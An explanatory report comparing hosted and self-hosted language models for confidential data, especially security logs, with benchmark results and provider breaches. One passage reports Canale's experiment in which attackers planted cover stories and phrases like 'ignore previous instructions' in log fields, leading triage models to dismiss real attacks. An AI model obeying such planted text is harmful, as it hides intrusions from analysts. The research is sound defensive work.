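# Cloud-hosted or local: confidentiality, data-sharing rules and cost in choosing where a language model runs

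## Where a prompt goes, and the ways of hosting a model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions, summarises documents and writes software. Most organisations use a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company and which users reach over a network. An organisation can also self-host, which means running a model on servers it operates itself. The difference matters because using a hosted model means sending the prompt to another company. The prompt is everything a user sends to the model in a request, including the typed question and any attached material, such as a contract, a patient's notes or source code.

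In early 2023, Samsung Electronics lifted a ban on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and within three weeks its staff had put confidential material into it three times. According to Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings*, one engineer pasted in faulty source code from a semiconductor database and asked for a fix, another wanted to optimise code that identifies defects in Samsung equipment, and an employee asked for minutes of an internal meeting. Samsung then capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, well under a page of text. At the start of May it temporarily banned all such tools and warned that offenders could lose their jobs, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

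The problem was the terms of a consumer service, not a break-in. OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, and it told users that it could not delete specific prompts. OpenAI's right to train on a text did not prove that it had done so, and neither Dark Reading nor Gordon reported that anyone had recovered Samsung's code. Security analysts therefore overstated the risk when they warned at the time that anything pasted in would end up in the next model, where a stranger could extract it.

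Samsung restricted outside AI services and encouraged employees to use Gauss, its in-house system. In June 2026 it opened ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its consumer-device division, while its chip division had yet to set a date, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for all the company's staff in Korea, which appears to include the chip engineers. Their prompts still go to an outside company's computers, but this time Samsung bought a business contract with data protection and security controls that the 2023 chatbot lacked.

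### One prompt, there and back

Suppose an analyst pastes lines from a server log into an internal tool and asks why a group of logins failed. The tool calls OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send prompts to OpenAI's models. By the time the answer comes back, within seconds, the text has passed through several companies' machines, and copies of it can remain for a month or more afterward.

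OpenAI commits to encrypting prompts in transit with TLS 1.2 or later, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, so an eavesdropper on the network can tell that data is passing, and roughly how much, but cannot read it. The encryption ends before the prompt reaches the model, at Cloudflare, a company whose data centres around the world receive traffic for other firms' services. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, a register of the subcontractors that handle customers' data, gives the location as whichever Cloudflare data centre is closest to the user. Cloudflare decrypts the request and passes it on, so it briefly holds the prompt in readable form. A customer can choose the region where this decryption happens by using OpenAI's American or European address.

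The prompt next reaches OpenAI's gateway, the servers that check the customer's account and pick a machine to process the request. There or later, OpenAI may run the text through classifiers, programs that label content automatically. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, OpenAI reserves the right to do this with any business data, "including to better understand how our services are used", which is a wider purpose than catching abuse.

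The prompt then reaches a server full of GPUs, the processors that run large models. Companies other than the model's provider own many of these servers. OpenAI, for example, lists Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as its cloud infrastructure. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPUs first process the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then produce the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the prompt, or numbers computed from it, must stay in GPU memory until the answer is finished. Ordinary servers do this work on unencrypted data, so whoever controls the machine could in principle read it. With confidential computing, however, the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator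 cannot see it.

The numbers computed from the prompt, known as key-value tensors, take a lot of computation to produce, and many applications send the same long opening repeatedly, so the server caches them. OpenAI stores the tensors, but not the text, on the individual GPU machine, and a later request that begins identically can reuse them at a discount of up to 95%. On older models, the shortest-lived cache empties after five to ten idle minutes. From GPT-5.6 onwards, an entry can be reused for at least half an hour. The limit is 24 hours in every case.

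A cache can reveal information about a prompt even if it doesn't store the text. Someone who suspects what another user sent can submit the same words and check whether the usage report shows a cache hit. On recent models the match must cover at least 1,024 tokens, so this method works better for confirming that someone sent a known document than for uncovering an unknown one. OpenAI notes this problem for firms that serve many clients through one account, and advises giving each client a separate cache key. Noor and colleagues consider the leakage of prompts between customers through shared caches a general weakness of cloud serving.

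A far more readable copy of the prompt can go into the abuse-monitoring log, which a provider keeps to detect misuse. Under the terms in force in November 2026, OpenAI generates this log for all API use by default. The log may contain full prompts and answers, and OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires that or if OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to protect its services or somebody else from harm. Authorised employees may open stored API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and specialised contractors also have access. OpenAI's subcontractor list names TaskUs, in the Philippines, and Accenture, in the United States, Canada and the Philippines, as content moderators, and Cinder Technologies as the supplier of the platform. They get samples of content that OpenAI's models have flagged as breaching its policies, and the platform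 holds those samples only during the review. Traces of an attempted break-in are probably flagged more often than a marketing draft, so a security analyst who submits them is more likely to have prompts reviewed.

The copy that lasts longest is often one the customer's own programmers asked for. Several API features store a conversation so that a follow-up question can refer back to it. The Responses interface, one of the two main ways of querying a model, keeps its data for 30 days unless the programmer switches storage off. Conversation records and uploaded files stay until someone deletes them. ConductAtlas also preserves an unqualified statement by OpenAI that API inputs and outputs leave its systems after 30 days, but a customer who relied on that alone would be wrong about these features. Customers can hold the encryption keys to stored material themselves, which protects the copy on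 disk but not the text while the model is processing it.

If the analyst's tool lets the model call an outside service, that service's retention terms, not OpenAI's, apply to whatever the model sends there. The model's answer returns by the same route as the prompt and deserves the same care, because an explanation of failed logins will probably repeat usernames and addresses from the log.

Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing, with stated exceptions. OpenAI grants it only on approval, and then excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring log and ignores any instruction to store a response. For API customers with ZDR, Cinder and two data-handling subcontractors, Snowflake and Confluent, no longer handle the data. Cloudflare and the cloud companies still do, because the prompt must be transmitted and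 processed.

The exceptions need reading closely:

- Conversation records, uploaded files and several other features go on storing data even for a ZDR customer who uses them.
- Cached tensors survive for a while. ZDR accounts default to the short-lived cache on models that offer a choice, but GPT-5.5 does not offer it, and its tensors can stay for up to 24 hours.
- If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review.
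- OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers, after written notice.

### Seven ways of hosting, in order of customer control

The analyst's company could have chosen a different route. In the table, the organisation's control over its data grows from top to bottom.

| Arrangement | Whose computers process the prompt | What the provider may keep or do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The provider's and its suppliers' | In 2023 OpenAI could train on conversations; an opt-out followed that spring |
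| Business API | The provider's and its suppliers' | No training by default; monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| API with ZDR | The provider's and its suppliers' | No customer content in the logs, with the exceptions above |
| The same model resold by a cloud company | The cloud company's | Whatever the cloud company's own terms allow |
| Vendor's proprietary model on the customer's premises | Machines in the customer's building, which the vendor may help to manage | Nothing, unless the contract gives the vendor remote access or usage reports |
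| Self-hosted open-weight model | The organisation's own | Nothing; no provider takes part |
| Air-gapped model | The organisation's own, with no link to outside networks | Nothing; the prompt has no network route out |

The same developer can run the same model on the same rented GPUs for both the consumer chatbot and the API with ZDR, changing only the contract and some settings. Whether "ChatGPT" is safe for confidential material therefore depends on which ChatGPT service is used.

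When a cloud provider resells a model, the customer contracts with the reseller instead of the model's developer. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and sets its own cache rules there. It clears the in-memory cache within an hour of last use, and customers' subscriptions never share a cache. This mainly appeals to companies that already keep their email and files with Microsoft, since it adds no new recipient of their data. The table lists resale after ZDR, as the arrangement with more control, but this ranking is loose because a resold model with ordinary logging may leave more copies behind than a direct contract with ZDR does.

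The main distinction among models run on the customer's own premises is between proprietary and open-weight models. The developer of a proprietary model does not release its parameters, the billions of learned numbers that make it work. A vendor that installs such a model in a customer's building therefore has to protect the parameters there, and the customer depends on the vendor for updates and repairs. Anyone who accepts the licence can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer never sees a prompt. However, the customer has fewer models to choose from and must provide the hardware and staff. Disconnecting the machines from outside networks, known as air-gapping, closes the remaining route by which prompts could leave, but someone then has to carry in every software update by hand.

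### Four ways that sending data out goes wrong

An attacker may obtain the data by breaking into the provider or one of its subcontractors, or by exploiting a flaw in their software. Sometimes a flaw exposes data without an attacker. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, cite a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed the names, email addresses and payment details of active users. They also treat sharing infrastructure with other customers as a design choice with its own security consequences.

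Courts and police can compel a provider to hand over any prompts it holds, whatever it has promised its customers. In OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the part of its business contract that governs personal data, the company promises to tell the customer about a binding law-enforcement request "to the extent legally permitted". If the law forbids OpenAI from telling the customer, the customer may never learn of the request.

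The provider may keep the data or show it to a reviewer under its own policy. This involves no wrongdoing and often does not surprise anyone who has read the terms. Examples are the 30-day log, the contract moderators, and the consumer service's right in 2023 to train on what Samsung's engineers typed.

The transfer itself may break a rule even if nobody misuses the data. A law firm may have promised a client that no third party would see a document, or a hospital may lack the legal basis for disclosing a record. Sending the text is then a breach, even if no person reads it and the provider deletes it a second later. Under OpenAI's addendum, the customer takes on this risk by warranting that it has every right, consent and authorisation that data-protection law requires for the transfer.

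Shorter retention reduces the data that a thief, a court or a reviewer can obtain, so zero data retention (ZDR) improves protection against all three. If a transfer is forbidden, ZDR does not make it permissible. The organisation has to change the text, for instance by masking it (replacing names and other identifiers with placeholders before sending), get permission, or keep the work in-house.

European data-protection law distinguishes between controllers and processors of personal data. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The processor is a company that handles the data only on the controller's behalf, under a contract. Because of this division, a transfer to a supplier is not always a breach. In the European Commission's example, a brewery that hires a payroll company is the controller of its workers' data, and the payroll company is the processor.

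Under OpenAI's addendum, OpenAI is the processor. A controller may use a processor only under a contract that sets out the processor's duties, and the processor needs the controller's written authorisation before passing work to anyone else. The addendum has the customer approve the whole subcontractor list in advance and gives it 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. If the two sides cannot settle the objection, either may end the contract, so in practice the customer can leave but cannot block the subcontractor. The addendum covers only personal data, so source code like Samsung's, if it contained no names, would fall under the main services agreement instead.

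### Confidentiality, residency and independence

Sales pages and policy debates often conflate three separate aims. Confidentiality is about who can read the data. Data residency means that data must be stored or processed, or both, in a given country or region. Independence from foreign suppliers is about whether a company or government abroad could cut off the service, change its terms or compel the supplier to act.

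A data residency commitment may not cover where the model runs or all of a customer's data. OpenAI offers regional storage in ten places, including Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but it runs models in the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A Japanese customer can therefore store its files in Japan while GPUs elsewhere process its prompts. The commitment also excludes what OpenAI calls system data: account details, billing, usage statistics, and the templates that customers write to set the format of an answer. Even an empty template with fields for "diagnosis" and "HIV status" can reveal what kind of information the customer handles.

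People may confuse these aims partly because they sometimes come together. Outside the United States, OpenAI grants residency only to customers it has also approved for reduced retention, so a German firm that asks for European storage also gets better confidentiality. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* presents residency as a help with "local data sovereignty requirements", but the firm does not gain independence, because its prompts still go to OpenAI Ireland, whose parent company is American. Self-hosting an American open-weight model gives the firm more independence, since the developer cannot read its prompts or switch off a copy it has already downloaded. However, if the firm leaves the server open to the internet behind a weak password, it loses confidentiality even though it keeps independence and residency.

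## Giving system logs to a language model

An operational log is a time-stamped record that a computer, network or machine writes of its own activity. The analyst investigating the group of failed logins was reading one. Engineers search logs for the cause of a fault and security staff search them for intruders, and both struggle with the volume. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), the systems of a 200-person company, simulated to test security tools, wrote 415,040 log events a day. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) contains 90 test incidents built from published accounts of real system failures, with an average of 56,000 log lines each.

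Conventional tools look for fixed patterns, so a software update that rewords a message can break them. Language models handle new wording better, which *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), attributes to log lines mixing ordinary English with code-like identifiers. A model can recognise the same failure in two differently worded messages and write an explanation that an engineer can check.

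The identifiers also make logs sensitive. Ma and colleagues note that logs can contain user names, IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network), machine names, the network's layout, signs of security problems and, occasionally, personal data. Programmers write log messages for colleagues who already know the system, so they have little reason to hide any of this.

### What five log lines give away

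The following lines are invented, but each resembles something that ordinary software writes.

```
02:13:07 gateway2 sshd: Failed password for m.okafor from 203.0.113.45
02:13:09 gateway2 sshd: Accepted password for m.okafor from 203.0.113.45
02:14:31 hr-db01 mysqld 5.7.29: login payroll_svc from 10.20.4.17
02:15:02 hr-db01 cron: mysqldump -u payroll_svc -pTulip-4471 payroll
02:41:50 files-ext1 sftp: read /partners/norvik-clinic/referrals.csv
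```

An analyst might want a model's second opinion on system logs because the same events could be routine activity or a theft in progress. For example, an employee, or someone else using the employee's account, enters a wrong password and then the right one. A payroll program connects to a database, a scheduled job copies the whole database, and half an hour later someone reads a file that belongs to a partner clinic.

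| Field | What an intruder could learn |
|---|---|
| `m.okafor` | A working user name, and the pattern for guessing everyone else's |
| `203.0.113.45` | Where this employee connects from, possibly a poorly protected home network |
| `gateway2`, `hr-db01`, `files-ext1` | Which machines handle remote access, personnel data and outside file transfers |
| `Accepted password` | The gateway accepts passwords, so stealing one may be enough |
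| `5.7.29` | The exact database release, and so which published flaws to try |
| `10.20.4.17` | An internal machine that can reach the payroll database |
| `-pTulip-4471` | The payroll database's password |
| `norvik-clinic/referrals.csv` | The name of a partner that shares patient referrals, and where they are stored |

The password got into the log by accident when a programmer typed it into a command and the scheduler recorded the command. The last line contains no patient's name, but if the company holds the clinic's files under an agreement that forbids disclosure to third parties, it has to work out whether the agreement covers file names and transfer records before it sends the line anywhere.

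European data-protection law covers information about an identifiable person, so whether an IP address is personal data depends on whether its holder can link it to someone. If 10.20.4.17 is one employee's laptop, the company can use its own records to link the address to that employee and see when they were working. If it is a shared server, the address alone doesn't relate to any particular person. An outside address is often harder to judge, because the internet provider may be the only party that knows whose line it is. In this log, the address is personal data because it appears next to a user name.

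### What masking leaves behind

Thorough masking turns the five lines into this:

```
02:13:07 HOST_1 sshd: Failed password for USER_1 from ADDRESS_1
02:13:09 HOST_1 sshd: Accepted password for USER_1 from ADDRESS_1
02:14:31 HOST_2 mysqld VERSION_1: login USER_2 from ADDRESS_2
02:15:02 HOST_2 cron: mysqldump -u USER_2 -pSECRET_1 DATABASE_1
02:41:50 HOST_3 sftp: read PATH_1
```

That is a large improvement, since an intruder can no longer use the password or look up the database's flaws. But the fixed wording of the messages shows that the organisation runs MySQL, accepts password logins and copies a database with a scheduled job. The repeated placeholders show that one account logged in to the database and copied it 31 seconds later. A few more nights of the log would show whether the copy always runs at 02:15, and so when a large data transfer would look normal.

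Rare events are the hardest to hide. If the same log records a crash at 14:06 and customers complained in public about an outage at that time on the same day, anyone who matches the two knows whose network the placeholders describe. A colleague who remembers who was working at the time can identify USER_1, and can then link every other line with that placeholder to the same person. The company itself can always identify USER_1, because it has to keep the list that matches placeholders to names in order to use the model's answer.

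Masking software also makes mistakes, both missing sensitive values and removing useful ones. A log message consists of a fixed template, such as "user * logged in", and the variable values that fill it. Masking aims to replace the sensitive values. Ma and colleagues point out that the boundary between template and values is often ambiguous and that the same word can be a symptom, a setting or the name of a component. A program that searches for "password=" would miss the password in `-pTulip-4471`. Removing every number would remove the version, but also the error code that explains the fault.

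Stricter masking could use a fresh placeholder each time a name appears, so that nobody could link the lines. This would also prevent the model from linking a failed login to a successful one on the same account. Canale measured a similar loss when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small hosted model from Google, sorted security alerts without tables that connect accounts, devices and their owners. The share of attacks that still reached a human analyst was 30% with the tables and 21% without them, with no reduction in false alarms.

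File names and command details matter in the same way. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, which uses a language model to find attacks in the logs of individual computers. On one dataset, SHIELD missed 55 of the 123 programs, files and addresses involved in an attack. Fifty of those misses came from a command that the log recorded only as `/home/admin/profile`, with no file names or other context. Heavy masking would remove such context from many more commands. Sun and colleagues conclude that anonymising logs reduces the risk of using a hosted model but cannot remove it, because an attacker may infer hidden values from what remains. They base this on other researchers' work and did not try such an attack on their own logs.

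### How well in-house models read logs

An organisation that does not trust masking can keep its logs in-house by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Ma and colleagues found that privacy limits push many practical designs toward local models or a mix of local and hosted ones, and that customers of a hosted service often cannot see how the provider stores, reuses or routes their prompts. They also found little rigorous testing in production. Most studies use a few public collections of logs, where confidentiality is not at stake. Of the 25 fault-diagnosis studies in their main table, 16 used a proprietary model from OpenAI or Anthropic, including one on log files with private data. Much of the published evidence on diagnosis therefore comes from hosted models, which an organisation with confidential logs is trying to avoid.

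SHIELD is one of the earlier attempts to compare cloud-hosted and local models. A small program trained on normal activity scores every event by how unusual it is and keeps at most three half-hour windows. A language model picks suspicious commands out of those windows, and ordinary software gathers up to 500 connected events. The model then receives these events with a profile of what the computer normally does, names the programs, files and addresses the attacker used, and writes an account of the attack.

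Sun and colleagues tested four language models in this system on 9.5 million events from a simulated attack staged by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 found 68 of the 123 items with three false alarms. It scored 0.73 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Two proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Sonar Reasoning Pro, scored 0.70 and 0.72. The open-weight Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.19.

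This is weaker support for running models locally than Sun and colleagues take it to be, because DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and their own server had a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, far too little to hold it. They priced the model by the token, as a customer of a hosted service would. Llama, the open-weight model that an ordinary security team had some chance of running, did badly. All four models are also old by now.

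*SLS-Bench*, a more recent paper from researchers at the monitoring company Dynatrace, reports less favorable results for open-weight models. Each model could write and run Python code to search an incident's log file, then had to report what had failed, in what order and why. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the reports against a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant a good match.

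| Model | Availability | Score | Minutes per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Proprietary | 0.73 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | Proprietary | 0.61 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, low effort | Proprietary | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | Open-weight | 0.49 | 7.9 |
| MiniMax-M2, 230 billion | Open-weight | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 685 billion | Open-weight | 0.27 | 11.8 |
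| Ministral 3, 14 billion | Open-weight | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | Open-weight | 0.06 | 5.1 |

The best open-weight model, which needs a large multi-GPU server, did about as well as OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on its lowest setting. The models that would fit on one or two graphics cards barely managed the task. OpenAI's models came top, which calls for some caution because GPT-5.2 generated the simulated logs and the reference answers and gave half of the grades. However, Claude's grades put the models in almost the same order, and a shared style seems unlikely to explain a gap this wide. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 0.73 probably understates what a hosted model can do now. Open-weight models have improved too, so the gap could now be wider or narrower.

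Smaller comparisons from 2026 fit this picture only in part. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well four models could separate real attacks from false alarms in 135 alerts. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms and still caught most real attacks, and the paper reports a consistent gap between the most advanced models and weaker ones. In *TriCalRAG* (2026), by contrast, a local model and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 erred in the same direction on each of four log collections, over-predicting on two and under-predicting on the others. This suggests some errors come from the logs and the wording of the task, and that paying for a small hosted model does not fix them.

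Many questions about logs are much easier than reconstructing an incident from 56,000 lines. *LogRouter* (Coskuner, Zeybel and Dolan, 2026) describes a question-answering system at TUBITAK BILGEM, a Turkish state research institute that runs a data platform for public bodies. The logs are not allowed to leave the organisation, and the models all run on one NVIDIA RTX 8000 graphics card, whose memory limits them to 32 billion parameters.

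An early version sent every question to one large model, which wasted computing time and gave wrong answers to questions such as how many errors had occurred in the last hour. The current version first checks the wording of the question against a short list of patterns:

- A request for a particular line goes to an ordinary database search, with no language model involved.
- A request for a count goes to a 14-billion-parameter coding model, which writes a database query. The user gets the database's number without any rewriting.
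- A request for an explanation goes to a general model, along with relevant excerpts from the logs. A second check chooses between a 14-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model, using cues such as the question's length and words like "compare" or "root cause".

Coskuner and colleagues tested this on 70 questions about four public log collections, and the system chose the right route for 62. On the Linux logs, searches took less than a second, counts took less than four seconds, and explanations from the smaller model took about 27 seconds. In a separate test that gave the models log excerpts directly, the routed system averaged 46 seconds per answer, compared with 102 seconds when the largest model handled everything. The routed system's answers scored 0.73 for correctness, compared with 0.78 for the largest model's.

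The router accounts for less of the speed than those figures suggest, because the 14-billion model alone also took 46 seconds and scored 0.72. Compared with the small model alone, routing mainly improved faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the log excerpts support, from 0.80 to 0.86. The same 14-billion model graded correctness, and Coskuner and colleagues developed the patterns on part of the log collection that supplied the test. The trial is good evidence that models on one graphics card can answer routine questions about logs at a tolerable speed, but it did not include a hosted model, so it does not show how much quality an organisation gives up by running models in-house. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) offers similar evidence on speed, with local models of 27 and 30 billion parameters each completing 100 alert investigations in under an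 hour on a single consumer graphics card.

Canale (November 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison, between Google's hosted Gemini 4 and Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on almost any modern graphics card. In this set-up, rules and statistics turn events into alerts, and the language model decides which alerts analysts can skip. Alerts above a set level of risk go straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss the rest only if it reports at least 90% confidence that they are harmless.

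Three simulated two-day periods contained 209 attacks, of which the rules and statistics detected 127. For 25 of these, the model's verdict decided whether an analyst would hear of the attack. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale trained Qwen3-4B on 1,208 alerts with known answers. After one pass through the training data, Qwen3-4B missed 15 of the 25. After two passes it missed none but let through 10.2 false alarms a day.

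A tiny local model can therefore come close to a leading hosted one on a narrow task if it is trained on examples with correct answers, which the simulator supplied here. Few real organisations have seen enough confirmed attacks to assemble such a set. Gemini 4 missed no attacks in the first test, but on three new simulated periods it missed 4 of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. Canale did not test the local model on those periods. At about 80 alerts a day, the hosted model was also much cheaper than a dedicated GPU, though the price comparison changes with volume.

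### Filtering in-house and asking outside

SHIELD and Canale's system both filter the logs before the main model reads them. A mixed design runs this filter inside the organisation and sends only the remaining logs to a hosted model, usually with the names masked. Ma and colleagues think that passing only the difficult cases to a stronger model is often the most practical compromise, but they base this on comparing designs and did not measure it.

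Sending a language model alerts instead of the full log can greatly reduce the volume of data it receives. In one of Canale's experiments, 422,509 events a day produced 85 alerts. Each alert carried up to 25 events, so the model received at most about 0.5% of the log.

Someone who broke into the provider would have less to read, but that half a percent is the part an intruder would most want. It consists of the suspicious events and the tables that show who owns which device. The context that makes a model accurate also makes the prompt sensitive. SHIELD's prompts, for example, include a profile of the programs that a computer normally runs and how often. In *SLS-Bench*, the log file could in principle have stayed in-house, since the model worked by writing code and reading the output. But in the ten runs that Iakovlev and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 first requested an overview that included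 the machines, services and errors.

A filter also doesn't help with a rule against disclosure, because sending even one line of the clinic's data breaks the agreement. Sending less personal data exposes fewer people, but the same legal conditions apply, including European rules on transfers abroad.

The filter also limits what the hosted model can find. In Canale's test, 82 of the 209 attacks never produced an alert, so no language model could have caught them. The filter found 113 of the 128 attacks whose types existed when Canale tuned its rules, but only 14 of the 81 whose types were added later. The quality of the filter can matter more than the choice of model. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks behind a simple filter and 67% behind a better one, with the same number of false alarms. These conditions were favourable because every system was logged and every account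 was linked to its owner. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and had no such links, Canale's systems found the staged attackers only once within a tolerable number of false alarms.

Using a small language model as the filter also risks hiding real attacks. When Canale let hosted models dismiss any alert they judged harmless, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also hid 31% to 44% of the detected attacks from analysts. If a local model screened alerts for a stronger hosted one, the hosted model could not correct a wrong dismissal because it would never receive the alert. Canale addressed the problem by having fixed rules decide first which alerts a model may close, which protected 80% of the detected attacks whatever the model's verdict.

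Attackers can also write part of the log, since they choose the names of their programs and the text of their commands. Canale had an automated attacker insert cover stories into these fields and try again whenever the model was not fooled. Orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but claiming that a debugging tool had approval for an urgent repair often did. Among attacks that the models had not already dismissed without a cover story, the attacker got Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to dismiss 56% within eight attempts and Gemini 4 to dismiss 17% within four. In the complete system, the same method failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, because each had set off another alert that the attacker could not reach. A local model that does the masking would read those fields too, so a persuasive enough line might lead it to leave a password in place, though Canale did not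 test this.

One mixed design uses a hosted model without sending it any logs. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, which uses language models to turn written reports about attacks into detection rules in Sigma, a common format that many security products can translate into their own searches. An organisation could have a hosted model write such rules from public reports and then run them over its logs in-house. The provider would learn which threats worry the organisation, but would not see its network. However, a model can write a rule for an attack only after somebody has described that attack. In Canale's tests, well-tuned rules caught 85% of attacks of the types they were tuned on and 22% of attacks of types added later. The rules also would not help an engineer find out why the payroll system stopped, because that answer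 is in the organisation's own logs.

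## Break-ins and traffic analysis at model providers

Organisations mask and filter the data they send to a provider, even though this can make the model less accurate, because they fear the provider will leak it. Providers and their suppliers do leak data, but of the four incidents described here, from January 2025 to October 2026, only the earliest exposed the conversations of a service's ordinary users. An outsider can also learn something about a prompt without breaking in, from the size and timing of an encrypted answer or from how quickly the model starts to reply.

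### DeepSeek's unlocked database

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for R1, the open-weight model that Sun and colleagues later tested on attack logs. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined DeepSeek's systems from outside and within minutes found a database that required no password. They had identified about 30 DeepSeek addresses that were reachable from the public internet. Most served harmless content, such as the chatbot's own page or the documentation. Two also accepted connections on unusual ports, the numbered channels through which a computer receives different kinds of traffic, and those ports led to the database.

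The database ran on ClickHouse, a program many companies use to store and search logs. One table held more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January, with chat messages in plain text, API keys (passwords that programs use to access a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found the database could control it completely. Wiz only listed its contents, but thought that an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz told it about the exposure. Fortune (2025) reported the exposure on 31 January.

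One conversation can produce many log entries, so a million entries does not mean a million conversations. Wiz did not say how many people were affected, how long the database had been open, or whether anyone else had copied it.

The conversations leaked through an operational log in which DeepSeek's services recorded users' messages. Deleting a chat might well have left this copy in place. A provider's promise to delete prompts, including a ZDR term, therefore holds only if its engineers' debugging logs follow the same rule, which a customer cannot check from outside.

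The weakness was in DeepSeek's hosting, so an organisation that ran R1 on its own servers was unaffected, although it could have made the same mistake with its own database.

### A contact list stolen from OpenAI's supplier

A provider's suppliers can also lose customer data, even if they never handle a prompt. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages on 8 November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reported that the hackers used such a message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems. Mixpanel replaced the compromised credentials and reset its employees' passwords, but it published no technical details of the intrusion, as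 SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* noted.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). An attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel that may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser types, and user and organisation IDs. It held no chats, prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the intruder, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. The notice mentioned only API users, but OpenAI corrected it in December to add that some ChatGPT users who had written to the help centre or logged in to the developer website were also affected. OpenAI said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

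No privacy setting on the API would have prevented this, since neither ZDR nor regional storage covers account details. A fraudster can use the stolen list to see who has an OpenAI account and often where they work, which makes a forged message from OpenAI more convincing. A customer who replies with a password could expose the files and conversations stored in the account. OpenAI warned its customers about such messages and advised them to turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but did not ask them to change passwords or keys. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

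### Two break-ins by researchers in 2026

An intruder who takes over a user's account can read prompts without breaking into the servers that store them. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security platform Hacktron said that on 25 July 2026 they combined two critical flaws and took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they used Anthropic's Claude and needed less than 72 hours.

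The researchers used a flaw in OpenAI's online forum to take control of accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Miranda (2026) in *Claude ayudó a hackear cuentas de ChatGPT de empleados de OpenAI*. Rao (2026) noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the attack was part of a bug-hunting programme. Companies run such programmes so that outsiders will report the flaws they find.

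The reported victims were OpenAI's own staff, but the same method could be used against customers. Encrypting stored conversations does not protect them from this method, because the service decrypts them for anyone it authenticates as the account holder. An intruder therefore gets much more from a ChatGPT account with months of saved chats than from an API account whose owner stores nothing.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither side had named the software's vendors or the flaws. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme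 that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems. The two companies describe the result differently.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Under 12 hours | Several days of failed direct attacks came first |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, internal Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records |
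| Conduct | It kept access to data to a minimum | It broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |
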